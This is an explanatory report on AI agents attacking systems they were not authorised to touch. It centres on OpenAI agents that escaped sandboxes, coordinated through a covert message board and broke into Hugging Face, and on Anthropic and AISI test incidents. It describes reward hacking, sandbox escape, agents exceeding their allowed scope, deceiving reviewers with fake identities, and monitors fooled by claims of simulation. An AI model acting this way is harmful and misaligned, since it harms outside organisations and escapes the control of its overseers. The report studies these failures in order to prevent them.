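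Thorstad thinks language models' understanding of morality makes them less likely to pursue a badly stated goal at any cost. He told GPT-4o, which he calls far from the best model, to imagine it was a superintelligent computer whose only aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible. When he asked whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up its research, it refused and gave sensible moral reasons. This shows that the model could recognise an outrageous plan when asked about it. It is weaker evidence about whether an agent would use a password it came across after failing at a task for hours, because nobody is asking that agent if doing so would be wrong.

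Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne compare AI systems to nation-states. A state may seek power without trying to destroy all rival states, partly because it gives some weight to the people who live there. An AI system might similarly seek some power without being willing to cause human extinction to get it.

These objections are much stronger against predictions of catastrophe than against predictions of unauthorised break-ins. Thorstad disputes the claim that agents would permanently disempower humanity. An agent that cares about human welfare could still use a password it shouldn't have, especially if the harm looks small or the agent thinks its user would approve.

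### Reward hacking

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many tasks, software scores the results, and the developer's training process makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. If break-ins score higher on average than honest attempts, training will tend to produce a model that breaks in, whether or not the model ever calculates which approach scores higher.

Reward hacking means earning a high score in a way the task's designer did not intend. Despite the name, it often involves no intrusion. Thorstad describes a system that was meant to stack a red toy brick on a blue one. Its designers rewarded it for the height of the red brick's top, and it learned to turn the red brick upright instead. Another agent, rewarded for reducing the number of dry tomato plants it could see, put a bucket over its head and stopped watering. If Harrow scored its agent by the number of invoices marked "matched",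 the agent could simply mark them all.

Reward hacking becomes an unsanctioned attack when the agent earns its reward by entering a system without permission, such as a server that holds the correct answers. A few faulty tasks may be enough to teach an agent to do this. Suppose 50 of 1,000 training tasks can't be solved honestly, and the agent happens to score on five of them by breaking in. Honest attempts at those 50 tasks earn nothing, so the five break-ins are the only successes on them that training can reinforce.

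### Three sources of an unsanctioned attack

If Harrow's agent did break into the archive, the break-in alone wouldn't show why. The agent might have broken in as a step toward matching the invoices. It might have repeated a habit that training had rewarded, whether or not it helped with the task. Or it might have a lasting aim of its own, such as gaining access to as many machines as possible, which it would pursue whatever Harrow asked.

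Harrow could compare these explanations by running the agent many times and changing one condition at a time:

| Possible source | Evidence that would support it |
|---|---|
| Sub-goal of the task | Break-ins almost disappear when the agent has the password, and stop when the task is done |
| Habit from training | Break-ins continue when they serve no purpose, mostly on tasks that resemble the training tasks |
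| Lasting aim | The agent uses its access for the same purpose across unrelated tasks, even when this costs it reward |

Suppose the agent breaks in during 30 of 100 runs without the password, but only 2 of 100 runs with it. Then most of the break-ins were probably a means of finishing the task. If it still breaks in during 28 of 100 runs with the password, the missing password can't be the main reason, and Harrow would need to look at what the agent does with its access.

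A habit and a lasting aim can look alike. Thorstad describes an agent that learned to open chests with keys. When its surroundings contained many keys, it collected them and ignored the chests. This is goal misgeneralisation, in which a goal that produced good results in training produces bad ones elsewhere. An agent rewarded for finding credentials in hacking exercises might similarly collect them on Harrow's network when it has no use for them. Blocking the agent's usual method could help distinguish a habit from a lasting aim. An agent acting from habit would probably repeat the same actions, while one with a lasting aim would be more likely to look for another way.

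Training records can provide further evidence. A learned habit would be a good explanation if copies of the model saved early in training rarely broke into systems, and later copies did so more often after break-ins had earned high scores. Usually only the developer has these records, as OpenAI does for the agents that broke into Hugging Face.

The explanations can also overlap. Training that rewards break-ins on many different tasks may teach a model to treat hacking as an ordinary way around any obstacle, making it more likely to break in as a sub-goal. A lasting aim is the hardest explanation to rule out because an agent may have a reason to hide it, a concern Thorstad acknowledges. Good behaviour in a test is therefore weaker evidence against a lasting aim than against a habit.

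### Do trained models maximise anything?

The decision tree and the inequality describe an agent that picks whichever option scores highest, but trained models may not work like this. Gallow asks why an intelligent system would need desires at all, since most technology does useful work without wanting anything. He assumes that it would have them, but only for the sake of argument. Thorstad also notes that many arguments for convergence assume that an agent has goals and optimises them, which may not be true.

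In *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, Turner and Tadepalli (2022) reply that a version of the theorem holds without perfect optimisation. It applies to "retargetable" decision-makers, which roughly means that changing a setting can direct them towards different outcomes. If one branch offers many more outcomes than another, most settings will direct such a decision-maker towards the larger branch. This removes the assumption that the agent always makes the best choice, but it doesn't address Thorstad's objection that training doesn't pick the settings at random.

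*On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) applies the same theory to trained models and predicts that they will tend to seek power insofar as they optimise the reward function used to train them. Researchers need experiments to determine whether a particular model optimises that function, because the theorem can't establish it.

The objection matters most for explanations based on a lasting aim, because the agent would have to pursue the same thing across many situations. It matters less for a sub-goal, because Harrow's agent only has to follow its instructions persistently enough to look for a way around a missing password, and it could do that without maximising anything. A habit requires no goal, since a model can repeat actions that training rewarded even when they no longer achieve anything.

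*Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence* raises the further difficulty that arguments like Bostrom's need an account of what it means to "promote" a goal. This is fairly clear for the archive, because getting the missing invoices makes the agent more likely to finish its task. It is much less clear for power in general, because control of Harrow's whole network might help with many goals the agent could have had but not with the one it has.

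## What happened when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face?

The break-in at Hugging Face began with problems much like Harrow Freight's locked archive. On 8 May 2026, an agent that OpenAI was training had to complete a spreadsheet using files on Google Drive, but its sandbox had no internet access. OpenAI had made the task impossible by mistake. The agent kept looking for a solution and eventually attacked Artifactory, a program that supplied OpenAI's agents with software packages and was one of the few things the agent could reach. The attack failed but left a file behind, according to OpenAI's technical report of 26 August.

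Four days later, another agent needed a missing file of protein data. It guessed that agents in other sandboxes might have the file, so it left a note in Artifactory asking for it. Other agents found notes like this and began writing their own. OpenAI had given them all the same login for fetching packages, so they could build this message board without exploiting any flaw.

By 26 May, agents had used a flaw in Artifactory to reach the internet, partly with information from the message board. An OpenAI team noticed the board and some forbidden internet access around that time. A month later, agents working on ExploitGym, the benchmark where they turn known flaws into working exploits, gained administrator rights over Artifactory. An alarm went off the next day. The on-call staff traced it to the ExploitGym test and saw that agents were using Artifactory as a message board, but advised that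 the test didn't need to stop.

On 4 July, the agents' heavy use crashed Artifactory. OpenAI found signs of the takeover, rebuilt the program, removed the shared login and reported the flaw to Artifactory's maker, JFrog. OpenAI restarted its hacking tests on 7 July. The leaders in charge of incident response still didn't know about the message board or its importance.

### From the sandbox to Hugging Face

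OpenAI then launched tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym tasks, with its safety filters off to measure their full ability. Two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research later spent six days at OpenAI studying what these agents did. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) report in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that about 95% of the agents in the attack ran on an internal research model. OpenAI had trained this model to be persistent and to work with other agents, and did not intend to release it. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which the public can use.

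On 8 July, one agent concluded that its task was impossible, because the rest of the program discarded the output of the flaw that the agent was supposed to exploit. It had noticed that it could create folders in Artifactory and that other agents were using the same copy, so it created a folder whose name was a request for help. Within three hours, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages. By the end of 13 July, about 1,200 agents had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files. They were at most about 6% of the agents that OpenAI had launched, but some had enough computing budget to keep working for days.

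The agents soon organised themselves. One with a large budget became a coordinator and, while it was active, sent about a tenth of all the assignments on the board. Agents often passed on parts of the assignments it sent them. In a random sample of 30 agents, nine had received work from this coordinator, directly or through other agents. Agents also posted requests to hold or veto an action, with mixed success. One announced a risky step and allowed about 40 seconds for objections.

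On 9 July, an agent gained full control of the virtual machine around its sandbox and tried to reach the internet. OpenAI's network controls blocked the attempt, but the agent then got past them by exploiting another flaw in Artifactory. Agents also took over a customer's application on Modal, a cloud computing service, and used it as a base for further work. They found login details on the public internet for an account at another company, which OpenAI has not named, and stored files in the account.

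The next morning, an agent found 14 Hugging Face users' credentials in a public dataset and posted them on the board. Early on 11 July, the same agent uploaded a dataset that made Hugging Face's servers reveal some of their secrets while processing it. Hundreds of agents dropped other work to pursue this. That afternoon, one of them ran its own commands on a production worker, part of the live system that handles users' datasets. In under 13 hours, agents went from this worker to administrator rights over several clusters, which are groups of machines that run programs together.

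About 700 agents joined the attack, and they ran code on 41 production workers. They copied four private code repositories, some private data and many internal credentials. They also changed one private repository and proposed including the change in Hugging Face's software, but it was never released.

Hugging Face published its own account on 27 July. It recovered about 17,600 of the attackers' actions, as skybrian, in *A technical timeline of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face*, quotes it. noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* gives the numbers for each day:

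| Day in July | Main activity | Actions recovered |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | Escape from the sandbox and preparation of an outside base | 3,779 |
| 10 | Reconnaissance | 1,135 |
| 11 | Movement through production systems | 7,677 |
| 12 | Access to the internal network and stored code | 3,892 |
| 13 | Copying of data and attempts to keep access | 1,130 |

About 44% of these actions took place on 11 July. Hugging Face rebuilt the sequence largely from logs on an outside code sandbox, and its dates match OpenAI's without relying on OpenAI's records. But it describes the attacker as a single AI agent driven by several models. Hundreds of agents had taken part, which could be seen only in OpenAI's records.

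### Discovery

The attack was already slowing when Hugging Face stopped it. At about 01:30 UTC on 12 July, many agents stopped running at once, including the main coordinators of the attack. Wijk and colleagues suspect that some outside process ended the agents' runs, but don't know what it was. Hugging Face cut off the remaining agents on 13 July.

Hugging Face's monitoring system, which uses AI to sort through alarms, had detected several unusual events. According to Vectra AI's *An autonomous AI agent compromised Hugging Face*, each event meant little on its own, and the company recognised the attack only after linking them. Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July without naming a culprit. Four days later, Axios' *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach* (2026) reported that the company blamed a system of autonomous agents for the entire intrusion.

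OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 17 July, but only as a customer asking whether the attack had affected its own data. Two days later, an alarm led OpenAI to another break-in, into its own research systems. Agents had escaped from Artifactory to the machine it ran on and then gained administrator rights over a cluster. Some of these agents ran on a different internal model and had found keys and code left behind by the earlier agents.

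While investigating this, OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials in the outside account the agents had used for storage. Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of these credentials because of the attack, and that the address of OpenAI's Artifactory had appeared in its own investigation. OpenAI therefore learned on 20 July what its agents had been doing since 11 July. OpenAI (2026) announced it the next day.

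OpenAI says its current system for monitoring agents' reasoning would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in. That would have been early enough to prevent it, but only if someone had acted on the alert. In June, staff had received an alarm, identified the test responsible and let it continue. OpenAI now expects staff to pause an activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that a severe alert is false. This addresses the failure to act in June more directly than another alarm would.

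### Causes

OpenAI found that no model had ever solved 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks. These made up 22% of the benchmark but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to be discussed as a solved one.

Many of the 198 tasks that remained unsolved at OpenAI are probably impossible. According to Wijk and colleagues, ExploitGym's makers estimate that 30 to 40% of the tasks can't be solved with the assigned flaw. That would be at least 269 tasks, which is more than the number left unsolved. Models may have earned credit on some of them through a different flaw, because OpenAI's version of the test didn't check which flaw they had used.

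Agents with larger computing budgets were also more likely to use the board. OpenAI had allowed some of them far more reasoning than its customers get. A longer run gives an agent more time both to exhaust the honest approaches to its task and to come across the board, and OpenAI's results don't separate these effects.

The third cause was that OpenAI had rewarded its models for going out of bounds during training. It discovered this by searching the reasoning they had written in earlier training runs. It had rewarded one agent that was supposed to recreate a software library by testing a hidden copy, but instead found a way to read the copy and submitted that. It had also rewarded an agent that had to publish a post with a particular time on it. The website offered no way to set the time, so the agent gave itself administrator rights on the machine and changed the time directly.

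In one of the runs that produced the internal model, this kind of probing became more common as training went on. Unauthorised communication between agents stayed about equally common, but its more serious forms, such as sharing data they weren't supposed to share, increased sharply. OpenAI thinks the unauthorised communication began because it had trained its models to work together through an official tool, and they continued to do so where the tool wasn't available.

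Some of the internal model's training also took place while agents could use the board and reach the internet through Artifactory. This would explain why agents were communicating again a day after the tests restarted, even though the rebuild had erased the old messages.

The examples show that OpenAI's training reinforced the behaviour, but not how much of the attack this explains. A model may also probe more as training goes on because it gets better at finding weaknesses. OpenAI could test this by training a second copy without the faulty tasks and comparing the two, but it has not reported doing so.

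### What were the agents looking for?

OpenAI concluded that the agents were trying to cheat by finding solutions to their tasks. The agents guessed that Hugging Face might store the answers, since it hosts so many datasets. Hugging Face reached a similar conclusion. *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) quotes the company calling the whole intrusion "an attempt to cheat the evaluation" and mentioning reference solutions among the things the agents expected to find. But Hugging Face could only infer their motive from their actions.

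Wijk and colleagues could also read the agents' reasoning, and they think most of the agents wanted to learn how the scorer worked. They had an AI model classify the reasons given by 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour for new recruits, early on 11 July. An agent could have several reasons:

| Reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Access to the scorer or information about it | 97 |
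| A solution, or records of other agents' attempts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
| Exploration, in case something useful turned up | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| A way to reset the program they had to attack | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

When the model had to choose one main reason for each agent, it chose the scorer for about 60% and solutions or other agents' records for about 30%. Wijk and colleagues did not check these labels carefully, and the two motives are easy to confuse because an agent that looks for a record of another agent's attempt may be trying to copy the solution or to see how the scorer treated it.

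Their account is still the more convincing one for the main attack, because most of the agents had little use for a solution. Many were already confident that their tasks had no solution. Agents on the board had also worked out how to produce the correct flags without hacking the assigned program. They didn't submit these flags because they had read the paper about ExploitGym and expected a judge to check how they had obtained each one. These agents still lacked information about the scorer.

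OpenAI's version of the test had no such judge, so the agents could have earned full marks by submitting the flags. They broke into Hugging Face partly because they misunderstood how the test was scored.

OpenAI's explanation fits the early stages better. In May and again on 8 July, agents searched Hugging Face for particular files and other material related to their tasks. The motive may have changed as more agents joined, and different agents probably had different aims, but they were reward hacking either way.

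### Agents knew the attack was out of bounds

The instructions for each task told the agent to use only the assigned flaw. In a sample of between 10 and 30 records, Wijk and colleagues found that agents often recognised that they or others were breaking the rules. They found no agent that thought attacking Hugging Face was part of its task. One wrote, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra." Another noted that the attack was outside the intended scope, then wrote, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue."

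Such doubts rarely stopped agents from joining. Of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours when the attack began, more than 90% took part. One agent decided that another was acting maliciously and declined to join. A second noticed that it could delete or restart Hugging Face's machines and chose not to for ethical reasons, but kept using the stolen credentials.

The agents could restrain each other, though. One found that it could send email from the application it had taken over and considered asking a researcher for access to a dataset. It first asked the board for consent. Another agent objected that this would be social engineering, meaning manipulating a person to gain access, and the first agent dropped the idea.

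No agent tried to alert a human. A search of about 1,300 records found only three to six agents that considered it. Some thought that reporting the problem wasn't their job, while others saw no way to report it and didn't look for one. OpenAI could have given them a simple way to report problems, but it's doubtful that many would have used it, because most agents regarded the others on the board as colleagues.

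### Sub-goal, habit or lasting aim?

The evidence best fits the view that breaking into Hugging Face was a sub-goal of getting a score, strengthened by habits from training. The agents on the board worked overwhelmingly on tasks that no model had solved, and they usually explained the attack as a way to get a score. The main coordinator hoped that Hugging Face's systems might control the programs its agents had to attack. It seemed to lose interest after other agents searched for a connection and found none. An agent that wanted access for its own sake would have had less reason to lose interest.

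A sub-goal doesn't fully explain why some agents risked or ended their own runs in experiments that could only help others. One agent agreed to sacrifice its run when other agents urged it to, even though it still had a very large budget left. An agent interested only in its own score would rarely do this, although many of the volunteers thought they had already lost their chance of a score. OpenAI had rewarded cooperation in training, so a habit of helping other agents is a plausible explanation.

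Habit explains these sacrifices without assuming that the agents had a lasting aim. Giving up a possible reward for the sake of the group might also suggest such an aim, but the group was still trying to pass the test, and nobody has shown that these agents would pursue the same aim in unrelated work. A lasting aim remains possible, because Wijk and colleagues did not investigate whether the incident was part of a broader pattern, or whether the agents would have done something more harmful in other circumstances.

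OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes the agents' actions as misaligned with the goals of their assigned tasks. This is accurate, but most of the agents were trying to get a high score on those tasks, which is what training had rewarded.

### Was it an outlier?

OpenAI calls the incident an outlier and attributes it to a rare combination of impossible tasks, models that kept working for a very long time, and messages from other agents that drew them away from their goal. The scale was unusual, since few organisations can run tens of thousands of capable agents on hacking tasks at once. Wijk and colleagues agree that agents using the board achieved things that a single agent probably could not have.

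The attack on Hugging Face may have been unusually large, but its causes had kept recurring for two months before it. Impossible tasks had led agents to attack Artifactory in May, during ordinary training on spreadsheets and protein data. OpenAI says it has so many training tasks that it is difficult to make sure every one can be solved as intended. It had also deliberately trained its agents to be persistent. Agents had built message boards in May and June, and on 8 July they built two within hours of each other. The founder of the larger one did not know about the other.

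Agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol also used the board, and one of them repeated the attack on a production worker. OpenAI hasn't published how many agents of each model it launched, so outsiders can't calculate which model's agents were more likely to join the attack. The two would have been equally likely if 19 times as many agents ran on the internal model as on GPT-5.6 Sol.

OpenAI's strongest argument that its customers face less danger comes from a test it created after the incident. The test measures how often a model attacks systems outside its task while working on ExploitGym. The harness and standing instructions OpenAI uses in its products could cut that rate by more than 99% compared with the simpler instructions used for research models. In other experiments, a second model that reviews risky actions before they run would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each attack record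 OpenAI tested.

If the first result holds, an easy change can prevent most of this behaviour. But OpenAI calls the result preliminary and says only that the rate "can" fall this far, which may describe the best case. OpenAI also attributes the harness to ChatGPT in one place and to Codex, its coding agent, in another. The published report doesn't give the number of runs or the rates themselves.

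A hundredfold reduction also might not make the danger a hundred times smaller. If 1,000 out of 20,000 agents would attack outside systems under the research instructions, ten still would under the product's instructions. A single agent started the main board at OpenAI, and a single agent found both the exposed credentials and the first way into Hugging Face. Ten agents might be enough to start another attack, although it would probably spread much more slowly if nearly all the others refused to join.

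### How independent was the outside investigation?

Wijk and colleagues can't confirm OpenAI's result because their investigation didn't cover the company's safeguards or planned improvements. It also excluded the incidents in training and the later break-in at OpenAI itself. They mainly studied the period from 7 to 13 July, didn't see OpenAI's report before publication and had no access to the internal model, which OpenAI had locked away. OpenAI's explanation of how training contributed therefore rests almost entirely on its own analysis.

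OpenAI also provided the data and could remove non-public information from the investigators' report. It was fairly open in practice. Its first records covered only about 30% of the agents' activity in the attack, but it later provided nearly all the records. Wijk and colleagues checked this by tracing 100 random messages to their authors, and think they had records of a little over 90% of the activity on the board. They took no payment but accepted about $400,000 worth of access to OpenAI's models. They say they didn't want to discourage companies from inviting investigators in future, and that this influenced some of their decisions about the report.

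The records were far too long for three people to read, so GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had carried out the attack, did most of the analysis. It made errors and tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agents it was reading about. Agents had also tried to mislead the scorer about their work, and at least 7% of the records contained small falsifications. The investigators saw no sign that these falsifications changed the overall findings, but they can't rule out having missed more serious ones.

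## How often do agents attack systems without being told to?

Nobody has measured how often agents attack outside systems in ordinary use. Most of the known cases from 2026 come from hacking tests. The rate in tests ranges from less than one run in a million to most runs, depending on the model, the task and which runs the researchers count.

The largest count comes from Anthropic, which began searching its records two days after OpenAI announced that its agents had broken into Hugging Face. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reported on 30 July that the company had reviewed 141,006 test runs and found six in which Claude entered real organisations' systems. In August, Anthropic found a seventh, from January 2026, in records that the first search had missed. It then searched about 481 million transcripts, including training runs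 and tests unrelated to hacking, and found no other case as serious.

### Seven runs at Anthropic

All seven runs were capture-the-flag exercises built by Irregular, the security company that also tested GPT-6 Astra. The instructions told Claude that it had no internet access, but a mistake in the set-up left it connected. They didn't specify which systems it was allowed to attack. Four of the runs attacked the same company, so Anthropic counts four incidents:

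| Model | Why it looked beyond its target | What it took the real systems to be | What it reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | It had accidentally made its target unreachable | Part of the exercise | Administrator access, more credentials and one person's data |
| Claude Opus 4.7 (four runs) | It couldn't find the flag, then found a real company with almost the same name | A real company that was part of the exercise | Credentials and several hundred rows of user data; one run deleted an account |
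| Internal research model | Its target shut down after 24 hours | Other competitors' targets in a copy of the internet | A company's application and cloud accounts |
| Claude Mythos 5 | It planned to reach the target through a public collection of software | A simulated internet | 15 outside systems and a security company's database |

Mythos 5 published a harmful package on PyPI, the public collection from which most Python software is installed. PyPI's security systems removed it within about an hour. Anthropic believes all 15 systems that ran the package belonged to security companies checking new software for malware. The two victims Anthropic had contacted by 30 July hadn't noticed the break-ins.

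### Did the models think they had permission?

In July, Anthropic attributed the incidents mainly to the faulty setup, saying the models had reason to think that everything they could reach was part of the exercise. It later withdrew its claims about what the models believed, and now thinks they were reckless and interpreted evidence in ways that let them continue.

Early in its run, Mythos 5 wrote that publishing the package would be wrong if the internet were real, then decided it was simulated. Anthropic later showed each result from the run, without the surrounding text, to separate copies of the model. The copies judged 79% of the results to be signs of a real system. During the run, the model clearly made that judgment after only 1% of its actions. This comparison exaggerates the bias, because the copies were asked about every result and hadn't read the false statement that there was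 no internet.

Replays of the run provide better evidence. Anthropic restarted Mythos 5 just before it committed to its plan and added signs that the internet was real. The share of replays in which the model acknowledged that its target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but it still went ahead in about 45% of replays, the same as before. A mistaken belief that it was in a simulation therefore can't fully explain the model's behavior. Only a message stating outright that the system was on the public internet made the model abandon its original route in every replay, and in 22% of those replays it looked for a simulated way to do the same thing.

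Opus 4.7 correctly identified the company as real, so its mistake was about what it had permission to do. In replays, it interacted with the company's systems 69% of the time. Adding a record that the business had existed for years barely changed that rate. A notice on the site forbidding access cut the rate to 23%, and nearly all of the remaining interaction was reading. A note from the operator forbidding access cut the rate to zero.

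### OpenAI's models in other tests

OpenAI (2026) disclosed on 4 August that one of its models had also attacked a real website during an exercise run by Irregular. The model had been told to find hidden information on a simulated network without internet access. The fictional target happened to share its name with a real site, which the model mistook for part of the exercise. It exploited a basic flaw, then found and used credentials to operate the site. Irregular noticed and told OpenAI on 29 July.

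Irregular has also reported related incidents involving other developers' models in the same testing environment. These cases are good evidence that models from several developers will attack a real system they mistake for a target, but weaker evidence of how often this happens, because one faulty environment gave all of those models the opportunity.

In September, Australian Prime Minister Anthony Albanese confirmed that an OpenAI agent had broken into the statistics portal of Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme, and accessed public and non-public files, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026). The article doesn't include the agent's instructions, so readers can't tell from it whether the agent knew it lacked permission.

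### AISI's 122 runs on the open internet

In late July 2026, AISI tested seven models in 122 runs on two cyber ranges. It gave the agents internet access so that they could download tools, and switched off the developers' filters against hacking. AISI's *Incident Report* describes 19 actions, in 10 of the runs, that went beyond the test and affected real people or organisations.

In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to add harmful code to a public software project. It used several invented people to pressure the maintainer to accept the code, but the maintainer refused. It also sent harmful files to real people and left accounts and instructions that later agents found and used. AISI's security team noticed unusual data transfers on 28 July, three days after the behaviour began, and stopped the tests within about an hour. AISI found no resulting harm outside the test.

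According to OpenAI, the agents' instructions identified the simulated networks they could attack and named several systems as off limits, but didn't explain how they could use the internet. AISI can't be certain when the agents understood that they were dealing with real people.

The totals hide a large difference between models:

| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Unsanctioned actions |
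|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 (21%) | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 (3%) | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |

If the runs were independent, chance alone would rarely produce such a large gap between Mythos 5 and Sol. But they weren't fully independent, because in one of its two actions Sol used an access token that another developer's agent had left in public. The other five models had no incidents in their 44 combined runs, which is compatible with an average rate of up to about 7%.

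### Why 10 in 122 is not a rate for ordinary use

Ten runs in 122 is about 8%, but this rate may not apply to ordinary office work, because these agents had their filters off and were told to hack a difficult target. In some of AISI's runs, a mistake in the instructions also made the agent think it had to go beyond the test to succeed. But some agents went beyond the test even when they had the information they needed.

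The figure also comes from a single evaluation that AISI investigated because something had gone wrong. If AISI had run nine other evaluations of the same size without an incident, the rate across all ten would be 10 in 1,220, or 0.8%. AISI is checking its past evaluations for similar behaviour, which should give a fairer total.

Anthropic's counts, by contrast, are misleadingly low. Six runs in 141,006 is about one in 23,500, and seven in 481 million is about one in 69 million. Most of the 481 million transcripts come from work in which the model had little reason or opportunity to attack anyone. Anthropic also counted only serious break-ins, while AISI included failed attempts and unauthorised use of outside accounts.

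The search may have missed cases too. A first scan selected 9.2 million transcripts with signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. The search found all four known incidents again, which is somewhat reassuring. But when Anthropic tried one of its existing monitors on the Mythos 5 run, the monitor flagged only about 1% of the model's actions because it was misled by the model's claims to be in a simulation.

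A useful rate would count only the occasions when an agent had both a reason and an opportunity to attack. Suppose a freight company gives its agent 10,000 tasks a year. The agent gets stuck on 1% of them, can reach a system it shouldn't use in a tenth of those cases, and breaks into that system 30% of the time. That makes three break-ins a year, or about one in every 3,300 tasks. Simulations can estimate the 30%, but nobody has published good figures for how often agents get stuck or how often stuck agents can reach such a system.

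### AISI's simulation with GPT-6 Astra

After the July incident, AISI recreated similar situations without internet access. It tested GPT-6 Astra before the model's public release, again with the filters off. The agents received a summary of earlier failed attempts at their task, according to Punto Informatico's *GPT-6 Astra può eseguire attacchi supply chain*, so the test measured what they did once the permitted approaches seemed to have failed.

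AISI looked for supply-chain attacks, in which an attacker corrupts software the victim gets from someone else. Help Net Security reports that Astra completed one against targets outside the test's scope in 29.2% of runs, GPT-5.6 Sol in 6.3%, and GPT-5.5 in none. In these runs, Astra wrote harmful code for another project and used fake identities to get a simulated reviewer to approve it.

AISI then rewrote the instructions to say that only the listed local systems were in scope. Astra still occasionally completed an attack. It had often asked for permission first, which the two older models never did, and received an automatic reply telling it to use its best judgement. Astra sometimes treated this reply as approval, even after noting in its reasoning that it was probably automatic. A human supervisor could have refused permission, so the automatic reply may have made attacks more frequent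 than they would be under supervision.

AISI's main caveat is that Astra may have noticed it was in a simulation and behaved differently as a result. AISI thinks the model might attempt the same thing outside a simulation, but the 29.2% figure doesn't measure how often it would. OpenAI's normal safeguards are also designed to block such attacks.

OpenAI found that Astra was significantly less likely than Sol to take harmful, unauthorised actions in realistic browsing and office work. A model may be more careful with a customer's files and still attack more often in a hacking exercise, where it can fall back on greater skill when other approaches fail. Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* fairly criticises OpenAI's launch announcement for leaving out the less favourable outside tests, although the system card describes them.

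### What raises or lowers the frequency

Anthropic also built simulations of the 2026 incidents and ran its models through them. In one, the model had to solve a hacking exercise whose only solution lay outside the permitted systems. In another, it had a coding task that it couldn't complete without probing or breaking out of its sandbox:

| Model | Severely harmful action in the hacking exercise | Attempt to leave the sandbox |
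|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 21% | 56% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 27% | 70% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 22% | 48% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 39% | 35% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 82% | 59% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 12% | 26% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 31% | 15% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 33% | 0% |

Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did much better than Mythos 5, as Anthropic emphasises, but in the hacking exercise they did no better than Opus 4.6 and 4.7, perhaps because the older models were less able to carry out a harmful plan. The improvement is clearer in the sandbox tests. The exact rates in the hacking exercise are a poor guide to ordinary use, because an automated tester was trying to provoke bad behaviour and because Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 took severely harmful actions only after stating, correctly, that the situation was simulated.

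Training probably matters too. In a simplified version of the Hugging Face attack, none of Anthropic's released models attacked the simulated company, but a version of Opus 4.8 that Anthropic had deliberately trained in environments that encourage reward hacking did so in 38% of runs. This supports the view that rewarding shortcuts can lead to break-ins, though the simulated attack was much easier than the real one.

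Many of the real incidents began when an agent was stuck, so letting it stop should help. The early version of Opus 4.6 tried to give up eight times, but a fault in the harness prevented it. Anthropic tested the internal research model with a working command for ending an impossible task without penalty. When the replay started just after the target had shut down, the model always used the command within four turns. When it started later, while the model was considering whether the internet was real, the model used the command within ten turns in only 40% of replays.

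Clear limits help too, but their effect can fade. When Anthropic reminded Mythos 5 which systems it could use, the model stopped immediately in 90% of replays when the reminder was the last thing it had read, and in 40% when it came three turns earlier. The original run lasted nearly 1,900 actions. A rule that Harrow writes at the start of a long task may therefore have little effect by the end, unless the harness repeats it or blocks forbidden actions.

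Anthropic estimated that the automatic checks in its coding agent would have stopped 66% of Mythos 5's actions and 55% of Opus 4.7's, but only 7% of the internal model's, perhaps because that model's attack looked like a normal exercise. Anthropic's separate filters against hacking would have blocked all three.

Cutting off internet access, if it works, prevents agents from attacking real outsiders. AISI did this for Zero Energy, a later and harder range. Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that a configuration mistake still gave the models more access inside the simulated network than AISI had intended. Such a mistake is much less dangerous when the network is not connected to anyone else's.

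## How does an attack by a misaligned agent differ from deliberate misuse?

An attack by a misaligned agent differs from deliberate misuse in what the person in charge wanted and in what the agent knew about its target. Here, an agent knows something if its instructions or the reasoning it wrote during the run stated it. The commands that reach the victim's server can be identical in both cases.

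In earlier AI hacking, as the law firm Alston & Bird (2026) pointed out, adversaries had explicitly told the AI to break in, and a person had stayed involved to some degree. The attack on Hugging Face had no malicious person behind it and, reportedly, no step-by-step human direction. Sorting by intent and knowledge gives three classes:

| What the person wanted | What the agent knew | Known case |
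|---|---|---|
| An attack on the target | It had orders to attack | The campaign against online shops |
| A test within set limits | It wrongly took the target to be permitted | The OpenAI model that attacked a real website with the same name as its fictional target |
| A test within set limits | The target was out of bounds | The break-in at Hugging Face |

Some cases fall between the last two rows. Techdirt's *Ninth Circuit* (2026) argued in August that Anthropic's models had reasonably taken the real internet for part of a simulation. Anthropic's later replays make "reasonably" hard to defend, because Mythos 5 went ahead just as often when it acknowledged that its target might be real. Criminal law has a similar category, wilful blindness, for someone who suspects the truth and avoids confirming it.

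An agent's belief that it has permission also isn't enough to distinguish misuse from an unsanctioned attack. According to Anthropic, GTG-1002's operators told Claude that it was doing authorised security tests, so an agent can think it has permission while a criminal directs it. That case is misuse because the operators intended the attack.

### Six differences

| | Misuse | Unsanctioned attack |
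|---|---|---|
| Choice of target | Someone with money, secrets or weak defences | Whatever seems to stand between the agent and its task |
| Motive | Profit, espionage or damage | Usually a score or a finished task |
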